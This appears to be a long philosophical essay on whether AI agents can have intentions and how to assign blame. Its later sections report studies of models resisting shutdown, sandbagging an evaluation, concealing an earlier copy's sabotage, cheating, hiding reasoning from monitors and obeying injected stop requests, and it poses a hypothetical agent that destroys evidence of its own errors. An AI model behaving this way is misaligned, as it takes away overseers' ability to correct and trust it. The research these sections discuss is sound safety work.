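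Scanlon agrees that intention doesn't usually settle whether an act is permissible. According to *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010), he thinks it mostly bears on how well the agent made the decision. He accepts some exceptions. For example, a bad intention can be a sign of further harm to come, and it can be wrong to mislead people about one's reasons. He sees blame as a response to meaning: to blame people is to conclude that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to them accordingly. A failed murder attempt reveals much the same attitudes as a successful one, although the bereaved may have more reason to change how they treat the murderer.

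Lillehammer replies with an example of deliberate humiliation. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest turned away from your performance in disgust. This is true, and your friends would have found out anyway, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks my reason is part of what makes this wrong, because without it the act would not be one of humiliation. McMahan answers Thomson that the terror bomber already has his reason, and might want to know whether he may kill the children for that reason. We can tell him no without asking him to examine himself.

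Lillehammer's example is convincing for insults, and probably for betrayals and threats too, since these acts partly consist in the attitude behind them. It is less convincing for ordinary damage. If someone destroys my only copy of a manuscript, I can object that they had no right to touch it, whatever their reason. I would still want to know the reason before deciding what to think of them.

### Intention and outcome in experiments

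Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, tested how much results affect people's judgments by giving participants short stories that varied what a character wanted, what the character believed would happen, and whether anyone was harmed. Participants relied mainly on the character's state of mind when rating how wrong or permissible an act was, but they also considered whether the character had caused harm when rating blame and punishment. Cushman suggested that people use two processes, one in which they start from an action and look for the mental state behind it, and another in which they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it.

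Cushman found that people who tried to hurt someone and failed received less blame and punishment if the victim then suffered the same harm from an unrelated cause than if the victim was unharmed. This is hard to defend as a moral principle, because the attacker did the same thing in both cases. A plausible explanation is that the failed attacker seems less relevant once another cause explains the harm.

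People also judge by results when they have money at stake. Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, had one player divide $10 with another by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but each die could produce any of the three splits. The second player saw which die the first had chosen and could then raise or lower the first player's earnings. Second players responded to both the choice of die and the result of the roll, even though they knew the result was partly chance.

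The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which participants who saw two stories side by side, differing only in the outcome, tended to blame both characters equally. Participants who saw only one story gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred that the character was careless from the fact that someone got hurt.

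If so, many people who appear to believe in moral luck are really trying to judge how careful someone was, and the outcome misleads them. An accident can be evidence of carelessness when we know little about what led up to it. But in these stories the conduct was the same whether or not anyone got hurt, so participants learned nothing new about the character from the harm.

Most such experiments use participants from rich industrial societies. *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) covered eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, as well as two Western communities. Participants judged wrongs such as theft and poisoning, committed either on purpose or by accident. People in every society gave some weight to intention or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly.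 Intention mattered a lot in Los Angeles and made little difference on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Its weight also depended on the type of wrong, so we can't infer how a society's members would judge a poisoning from the weight they give intention in a theft.

### How people judge machines

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of scenarios in which something went wrong or could have. Some participants read that a person had acted, and others read that a machine had done the same thing. The researchers concluded that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. Participants tended to be harsher on machines in accidents that caused physical harm, and harsher on humans in cases of unfairness. They also thought intentions varied much more among humans than among machines. This may partly explain why they judged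 machines more by outcomes, because people who think all machines have roughly the same intentions have little else to distinguish one machine from another.

Some research on self-driving cars supports this. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people read about accidents where the victim either survived or died. Participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and blame rose with the severity of the accident.

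Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found almost the opposite, that people blamed a robot less when the harm it risked happened than when it didn't. Their 513 participants read a story about agriculture in which a human, a corporation or an AI-driven robot knowingly risked serious harm, which happened in some versions but not in others. Participants attributed recklessness to the robot much as they did to the human and the corporation. They could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically, but they mostly didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible, such as the robot's maker.

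These studies' results may differ because they used different scenarios. In a car crash, the machine is the obvious cause, whereas a decision on a farm can lead people to ask who put the robot in charge. Whatever the reason, people judge machines by outcomes for some kinds of machine and harm but not for others.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) kept the harm the same and varied who had chosen it. In their stories, someone steals money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each party had caused the loss and could have foreseen it. The table gives the average blame ratings for five versions of the story.

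| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking accounts, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

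Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen to do something illegal. When the human and the AI had both gone along with the hacking, participants blamed the human more, whichever had given the order. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see an AI as less free to refuse. Participants blamed the AI no more for inventing the whole scheme, as part of a plan to gain power, than for choosing illegal means to a harmless goal. They also blamed the human about equally in these two versions, even though the AI had set the goal itself in the first.

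When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the stories, participants rated the developer as a major cause of the loss. They judged a developer that had skipped its security tests about as severely as one that had run them and ignored the results. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This description reduced the user's average blame from 50 to 28 when the AI had chosen the illegal means, although the user had done nothing different.

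The money is lost in every version, so these experiments can't show how much the loss contributed to the blame. They do show that people are sensitive to what a machine seems to have chosen, at least when the story states it plainly. Someone judging a real incident usually has to infer the machine's choice from incomplete records.

Manoli and colleagues found that blame can also spread from one machine to others. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, an assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of that assistant and of assistants like it, whether it was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and the misconduct lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general but not of humans.

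### Why the experiments don't settle the question

Even if most people blame the first lorry driver more, it doesn't follow that he deserves it. The experiments give some grounds for doubting that people have a good reason to blame him more, because similar participants answer differently depending on whether they see one story or two. Those who see both know that the conduct was the same, so their answer is probably the better guide to what people think about luck once they have noticed it.

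Explaining where a reaction comes from doesn't justify it either. If we resent accidental harm because resentment makes people careful, that explains why the habit survives and may be a reason to keep it. But a useful practice can still treat some people unfairly, as Smith recognised. The variation that Barrett and colleagues found doesn't help us choose between standards, since either side could be mistaken, or different rules could suit different ways of life.

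People's reactions are still some evidence. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that the best explanation of why we feel more guilt after causing harm is that we really are more to blame. This would be persuasive if nothing else explained the guilt equally well, but agent-regret and the tendency to infer carelessness from bad results explain much of it. Kant's side has the stronger argument about the degree of blame, though a driver who kills a child, unlike the luckier driver, has a death to answer for.

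The findings about machines need the same caution. If people blame an AI less because they think it can't refuse an order, their judgment would be mistaken for a system that can. People who investigate real incidents are also like participants who see only one story. They hear about the AI agent that deleted a customer's records, but not about the equally careless one that happened to delete nothing important. As a precaution, someone could rate the agent's conduct before learning what damage it did.

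## Can an AI model have intentions?

Suppose an AI agent deletes a server's activity log, which frees disk space but also destroys the only evidence of a mistake the agent made earlier. Saying that the agent was covering its tracks means that it deleted the log in order to destroy the evidence. If AI models can't act with intentions, that claim is false of every model, and we can judge the deletion only by its outcome and by how much care someone took.

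People disagree about whether an AI model can have intentions partly because they mean different things by "intention". Some think it requires a mind that endorses its own acts. Others require only that the agent's choices depend on their results in the right way. An agent can have this second kind, called functional intention, whether or not it is conscious.

### Outputs that nobody stands behind

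In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. A person who deliberately deceives someone is committed to a course of action and can answer for it, unlike a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Keshet thinks only an agent that takes its actions as its own, and whose thoughts mean something to it, can be committed in this way.

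Philosophers call meaning of this sort intrinsic intentionality. "Intentionality" here means being about something, rather than intending to do something. When a woman sees a dog in the yard and thinks that it is there, her thought is about the dog. If there were no dog, she would be mistaken. A thermometer's reading seems to be about the temperature, but only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it would be odd to call it mistaken.

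Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer because of how they work. A model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a program then picks one, usually with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Keshet points out that this randomness, though it may look like choosing, doesn't make the model the author of its answer. Models that reason at length before answering are no different on this view, because they produce their reasoning in the same way. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, and it can't reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

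Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but we would look for an intention in what makes an action probable, not in the random pick. If an agent deletes the log in 99 runs out of 100, we want to know why deletion is so probable. If we removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, we would still want to know why the agent deletes the log.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes models learning to predict the next token of human text and states that sampling plays no part in training, which fits only the first stage. In training by reward, the model samples its own attempts, so a coding agent has learned partly from the results of its actions, such as whether its program ran. This doesn't give the agent commitments, but it weakens the claim that its words connect only to other words.

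Describing how a model picks tokens can't by itself settle whether it has intentions. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, and a complete description of someone's neurons wouldn't mention reasons or commitments either. We would need an argument that picking tokens rules out acting for reasons even though firing neurons doesn't. Keshet's better argument is that a model has no single point of view from which it could own or disown what it writes in different conversations.

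Even if that is correct, it is an argument about responsibility rather than intention. A cat stalking a bird has made no commitment that it could defend or take back, but it acts in order to catch the bird, which is all that Duff's definition of an intended effect requires. A model might likewise intend a result without being a suitable target for blame.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the most effective way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, which he called the intentional stance (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). If we suppose that the agent with the log wants disk space, we can predict that it will look for other large files next, and will leave the log alone if someone installs a bigger disk. If we suppose that it wants to hide its mistake,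 we can predict that it will try to delete the backup copy of the log too, however small. We can make either prediction without knowing how the model works internally.

Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. That is true, but an administrator deciding whether to give the agent access to the backups mainly needs to know which prediction is right.

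A more practical worry is that people adopt the stance too easily. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA thought it had understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think language models are different because the impression of talking to an agent lasts, whereas with ELIZA it soon disappears. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing model may just create a stronger illusion. They prefer to call a system that pursues goals with some autonomy an "agentic tool", because the term doesn't presuppose human-like intentions.

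How an agent talks is therefore weak evidence of what it intends. We learn more by changing its situation and seeing whether its behavior changes. An agent that wants disk space should behave differently once it has plenty, whereas the triangle in the film would have followed the same path even if someone had erased the circle it was "chasing".

### Taking away the reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Ward and colleagues refined it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the paper with the robot surgeon. As in that example, an agent intends a result if, were the result guaranteed anyway, another action would serve the agent at least as well.

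Suppose the effort of deleting the log subtracts 1 from the value of doing so. Agent A values the freed space at 3 and the loss of evidence at 0. Agent B values them at 0 and 3, and agent C values both at 3. Leaving the log alone is normally worth 0 to each agent, so all three delete it. The table shows the value of each choice to each agent.

| Agent | Delete the log | Leave it, with the space freed anyway | Leave it, with the evidence lost anyway | Leave it, with both guaranteed | What the agent intends |
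|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Freed space |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Lost evidence |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Both |

If the space is going to become free anyway, A does better by leaving the log alone (3) than by deleting it (2), so freeing space was its reason for deleting the log. If the evidence is going to disappear anyway, A still does better by deleting the log, so the loss of evidence was a side effect. For B, destroying the evidence was the reason and the free space was the side effect. Yet A and B issue the same command, and the server ends up in the same state.

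Agent C shows why the definition has to be more complicated. If we guarantee the space, C still deletes the log to get rid of the evidence, and if we guarantee the loss of the evidence, C still deletes the log for the space. Taking the results one at a time, we would conclude that C intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem with a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb for either of them. Their solution is to consider results in sets. Let U(a) be the expected value of the action the agent took. Let U(a′ with Y) be the expected value of an alternative action when the results in set Y turn out just as the first action would have made them. The agent intends the results in Y if

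U(a) ≤ U(a′ with Y)

and no smaller set within Y meets the same condition. For C, the set has to contain both results, since 5 is less than 6 but more than 3. For A, the space is enough by itself, so the evidence drops out.

Ward and colleagues found a problem in the next step, which goes from what an agent wants to affect to the particular result it wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks the best result that the agent considers possible. For example, a program might recommend videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the program, but its recommendations can't cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing a result only in the circumstances where the agent's choice affects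 it. They prove that on their definition an agent can't intend a result that it believes it can't influence.

The answer also depends on which alternatives we compare. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin a new pair of shoes. The person saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the test detects an intention to save George but not the wish to protect the shoes. It detects that wish only if we include saving Tom and Jim among the alternatives.

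The same is true of agent A. Suppose it could have freed the space and kept the evidence by moving the log to an archive, which would have taken 2 units of effort instead of 1. Archiving would then have been worth 1 to A and deleting 2, so A chose deleting over archiving to save one unit of effort. A still didn't intend to destroy the evidence, but its choice shows how little it cared about keeping it.

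What an agent intends under this definition also depends on how we divide up events. If we treat "the log is gone" and "the evidence is gone" as one event, A intends that event, because it is A's means of freeing the space. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar choice in a case where a runaway trolley hits and kills a man. They think it is appropriate to treat the collision and the death as one event if the person responsible can't imagine one without the other. So to say what an agent intended, we have to know something about how it understands its situation.

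### Trying the test on real systems

Applying the definition requires a table of values like the one we made up for A, B and C, and nobody has one for a real model. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version that doesn't require the table. We guarantee the result in advance and see whether the agent acts differently. In the log case, we could enlarge the disk and run the agent again. If it now leaves the log alone, it probably intended to free up space. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original as long as the agent always makes the best available choice, however we change its situation, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

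They first apply it to agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level as before, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. It changed course when the coin moved, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. In the original levels, both agents would have appeared to intend this.

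Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

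In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice and stopped hinting, but if the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting at bananas. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 treated "monkey" as a means to an end. It wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, hinted at monkeys, and turned to bananas once the user had said the word.

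GPT-4 gave up a plan when the reason for it disappeared and kept the plan when something irrelevant changed. That is a simple kind of responsiveness to reasons, even if correlations in a very large amount of text produced it. It therefore bears on Keshet's claim that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. But it isn't yet a commitment that GPT-4 could answer for.

In the most instructive trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. When the researchers repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make explosives, because it stopped helping once that result was guaranteed.

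Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make them. Or it may have understood from the start but put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only when the user named C-4, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

On either interpretation, the extra sentence both guaranteed a result and drew GPT-4's attention to something. The ambulance trial has the same weakness, since a user who has called an ambulance seems more likely to really be having a heart attack. Any change we describe to a system that responds to text is also a message to it, so we can't easily fix one result while leaving everything else as it was. Enlarging the disk without mentioning it would be a cleaner test than telling the agent that space no longer matters. There were also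 only a few demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how often the test would mislead.

Another objection is that the behavioural test is too easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and leaves it off if the sun has already warmed the room, so it seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. That seems reasonable, though it makes functional intention a matter of degree. A thermostat responds to one thing in one way, while GPT-4 adjusted its hints to whatever the user said and worked through an intermediate step.

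### Intention as a design setting

If it is a matter of degree, we could try to measure it. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes an "intention quotient", a numerical score for use in working out who is responsible after an autonomous system has caused harm. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would score a system before anything goes wrong. They define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour with five aspects, and they make no claim about consciousness:

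- Purpose is keeping to a stable objective.
- Foresight is anticipating consequences.
- Volition is starting things without a prompt.
- Temporal commitment is sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence is taking steps, and giving explanations, that fit together.

Evaluators would score each aspect from 0 to 4 and take the average. An average below 1.0 puts a system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being asked and suggests negotiating positions. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, and suggest requiring the lawyer to approve the key clauses.

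They argue that designers choose how much intentionality to build in. Giving a system less memory lowers its temporal commitment, limiting how far ahead it plans lowers its foresight, and restricting the actions it can start on its own lowers its volition. They recommend keeping a system at a level that suits its use, such as level 1 or 2, and not letting it reach the highest level by default. This is still only a proposal, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores, that human raters may disagree, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

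The score could help someone decide how closely to supervise an agent, but it wouldn't show what the agent intended on a particular occasion. A and B might plan and remember equally well and both score 3.0, even though only B was destroying evidence on purpose. The average can also hide the lack of an ability that intention requires. An agent that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, but it couldn't intend anything, because an agent can intend only what it foresees.

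Lowering the score also may not make an agent safer, because reducing foresight alone could replace deliberate harm with careless harm. An agent that plans less far ahead is less likely to work out that it should destroy the evidence, but more likely to delete it without noticing. Chiappetta and Mahari partly allow for this, since they would restrict long tasks and unprompted tool use when an agent's foresight is poor.

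### Whether a machine could have cetana

One might object that if designers can strengthen or weaken an agent's intentions, those intentions belong to the designers. For Buddhist writers, whether the intentions are the agent's own depends on what cetana (intention or volition) requires.

Doug Smith, a scholar of early Buddhism, argues in *A Will Without an Owner* that cetana (volition) doesn't require a self. He developed the essay with the AI model Claude. It starts from the teaching that a person is like a chariot, which is nothing more than its parts. A person's parts are form, feeling, perception, volitional formations and consciousness, and no self owns them. Every human volition comes from earlier causes, so the fact that training or a user's instruction produced a model's aims doesn't count against their being volitions. In Smith's view, we only have to ask whether a volition arises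 in the model's "stream".

Doug Smith's essay argues that an AI model may have intentions in part. Of the three Buddhist roots of bad intention, which are greed, hatred and delusion, delusion is the easiest to find in a model, because models often make things up. Even that might be plain error, since delusion in the Buddhist sense is tied to the conceit "I am". Greed and hatred depend on feeling pleasure and pain, and it is unclear how far models feel either. Smith concludes that the case for volition in models is strong for the parts of willing that involve thinking but weak for those that involve feeling. If a user tells a model to do wrong, each is partly responsible for the act, much as when one person orders another to do it.

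Karunathilaka (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Buddhist Thought*, a short conference paper, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that cetana requires a conscious mind and that an AI system, which consists only of physical processes, can't form good or bad intentions. On this account, when an AI system causes harm, the karma belongs to the people whose greed, ill will or delusion led them to design, authorise or deploy it. Lin (2023), in *All about the human*, similarly argues that robots can't suffer and have no conscience, so there can be ethics about robots but not for them.

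Duckworth (2020), in *A Buddhist Contribution to Artificial Intelligence?*, partly agrees with each side. Duckworth thinks Buddhism helps us understand artificial intelligence because it has a theory of mind without an owner. But Duckworth stresses that machines reproduce the intentions and interests of the people and institutions behind them, including habits those people don't know they have. An agent that hides its mistakes might have learned to do so from an office culture in which everyone hides theirs. Duckworth doesn't say whether the machine would then have a cetana of its own.

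These writers disagree mainly about consciousness. The doctrine of no-self is a good answer to anyone who, like Keshet, insists that a will must have an owner, but it doesn't show that a will can exist without awareness. Doug Smith sets consciousness aside as something we can know only indirectly from outside. Karunathilaka seems closer to the older texts, since the commentators looked for a moment of aversion in the mind of a king ordering an execution, and aversion is something a being feels. But Karunathilaka's paper gives no real argument that a physical process can't have a mind, and it needs one because human bodies are physical too.

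Functional intention corresponds best to the immediate objective, among the things Harvey includes in cetana. Agent B would have an immediate objective and perhaps a motive. A Buddhist could accept that B deleted the log to destroy the evidence and still doubt that B had acquired any karma.

### The model, the run or the group

So far "the agent" has meant one thing that acts, but many copies of an AI model may be working at once, each with different instructions. The model itself is a file of numbers that training has produced. A run is one copy's work on one task, from start to finish.

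GPT-4 tried to make someone say "banana" only because its instructions told it to. Another run of the same model, with other instructions, would not have had that aim. A model may play a pirate in one conversation and a cautious accountant in the next, so it is misleading to attribute either role's aims to the model as a whole. Keshet's example of the contradictory advice about promises fits this view, since the advice came from separate conversations that need not be consistent with each other. A single run may still have intentions, because people's aims also change with their roles. A barrister, for example, may work hard to get a client acquitted even if she would privately like to see him in prison.

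We can apply the counterfactual test to a model that is playing a role if its actions have real effects. Unlike an actor playing a murderer, who neither kills anyone nor intends to, an agent playing a saboteur with access to a real server can actually delete a log, and we can test that deletion as usual. If a model only writes a story in which a character deletes a log, there is no deletion to test, and the character's plans are weak evidence of what the model would do with a server.

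For a particular act, the run is usually the best candidate for what has the intention, because it contains the plan and whatever the agent has found out about the log. The model has something more like a tendency to form certain intentions when it gets certain instructions. This tendency can spread beyond one character, as when OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins outside the "Nerdy" personality. Doug Smith makes a similar division when he compares karma with training. He says an act affects the agent only until the conversation ends, and any more lasting effect has to wait for the next version of the model.

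Intentions are harder to attribute to groups of runs. Suppose a planning run intends to destroy evidence and tells a second run, which intends only to free some space, to do so by deleting old logs. We don't need a group intention to explain this. But a system might also reliably destroy evidence that none of its runs intends to destroy, because its developers rewarded the runs jointly for producing clean reports. We could then apply the test to the whole group by removing the evidence beforehand and checking whether the runs' collective behavior changes. If it does, the group has a functional intention that none of its members has. This is less strange than attributing a purpose to a company whose employees have only innocent aims, because the same reward has shaped all the runs.

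Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss how blame can differ between an individual and a group. In their example, fishermen all catch too much, and the fish stocks collapse. A fisherman who had good reason to expect the others to overfish is not very blameworthy, since his restraint would probably have saved nothing. Yet the fishermen as a group are almost fully blameworthy, because together they could have prevented the collapse.

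Unlike the fishermen, copies of one model will tend to make the same choice if they have the same instructions and information. A run that deletes its log because one more deletion won't matter is therefore probably one of many doing so for the same reason. If we judged each run separately, we might find very little wrong with any of them.

Memory can extend an intention beyond a single run. Suppose an agent deletes a log, runs out of time, and leaves a note telling the next run to delete its backup. The next run may do so without learning what the log contained. It would intend to delete the backup, but the reason for deleting it would exist only in the earlier run, and perhaps in the note.

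## How reliably can a model's intention be established?

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has put a bug in the program that monitors the agent. The agent may have been trying to escape supervision, or it may have made an ordinary mistake, and the company would need to respond quite differently to each. The researchers Aditya and Gerson, who use this example, call telling such cases apart "model forensics".

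An investigator can apply the counterfactual test by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the model still does the same thing. Investigators can also read the model's chain of thought, examine the activity inside its network, or ask it why it acted. All of this evidence can mislead, and there is no known correct answer to check it against. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments.

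### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, the research group Palisade Research gave models maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message warned the model that its machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that in the published study of thirteen models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

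These models may have wanted to survive, or they may have put an instruction to finish the maths ahead of a conflicting one to let the machine shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second explanation by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. A run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately.

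| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear instruction that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

Much of the non-compliance in the first condition was fairly harmless, such as trying to hand in the answers early. The clear instruction also ended all resistance by o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. A small replication published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clearer ones. A series with no resistance doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If o4-mini resisted in 3% of runs, about one in twenty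 series of 100 runs would still show none.

The last condition in the table is very close to the counterfactual test. When the researchers made sure that shutdown couldn't interfere with the maths, the resistance disappeared, so the models had probably resisted in order to finish the maths. This undermines the claim that they wanted to survive for its own sake, but a model that disabled the shutdown mechanism still intended to prevent the shutdown, as a means of finishing the maths.

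Ambiguity in the instructions doesn't seem to fully explain why models resisted shutdown. The instructions in BlueDot's replication asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and o4-mini still sometimes resisted. A person who ignored such a request would have trouble claiming to have misunderstood it. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs after an instruction to comply, and in 67% after a clarification. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

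One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. A clear order may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a model with no general tendency to preserve itself can still reason that shutdown would stop its current task, and that this reasoning was enough to explain the results. The reply seems right about these runs, but the objection still matters because a model with another unfinished task would have the same reason to resist again.

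Newer models resist shutdown much less often, at least when they can tell who is requesting it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions.

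In separate runs on the second benchmark, when the agents had no means of checking, the rate was 23.0% instead of zero for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 29.1% instead of 3.9% for Kimi K3. An agent that ignores a request it believes is forged is not defying its operator. But doubt about the sender can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

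Compliance is ambiguous too, because an agent that always stops when asked may respect its operator's authority or may stop for anyone. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of the 32 unauthorised ones.

### How a changed situation can mislead

Aditya and Gerson found that changing the situation was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives. In one test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, then discovered that the company's main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It raised the alarm in 65% of runs, usually by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35%. It approached zero only when they also removed several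 other reasons for raising the alarm.

Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made almost no difference at first. But after the researchers removed most of the other reasons, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Like agent C in the previous section, Kimi K2.5 had several reasons, so an investigator who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the country never mattered.

An edit can also change more than the investigator meant it to. In another test, DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not deploy it and would train the skill out of it. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. After edits to make clear that the user didn't want it to fail, the rate fell to 4.2%. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 had mostly misunderstood the user and was not protecting itself. This is plausible, since its reasoning showed the confusion.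 However, one of the edits moved the threat into a list of changes to the document and marked it as removed, so R1 may also have taken the threat less seriously.

### The chain of thought

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought to work out what to test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with the shutdown message despite an advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. Tests with the clearer instructions then confirmed that the conflict between the two tasks mattered.

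The chain of thought can also predict what a model will do. Kimi K2 Thinking played a game in which it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but could cheat by reading the number in a file. It read the file in 76.8% of runs. Whether it considered cheating early in its reasoning strongly predicted whether it cheated.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons affect its behaviour by removing them. Aditya and Gerson had DeepSeek R1 take a test and report anything suspicious. It found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making the test too easy, to keep models out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower. It often reasoned that it should be consistent with its earlier copy. When the researchers repeatedly made it rewrite sentences about the copy, concealment fell to 33.0%,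 so those sentences contributed to the deception, but most of the concealment remained without them.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses experiments in which researchers gave models hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. This doesn't show that they were hiding it, because nobody knows how often models leave out such details when they have nothing to hide. Training can make the omissions worse. When developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

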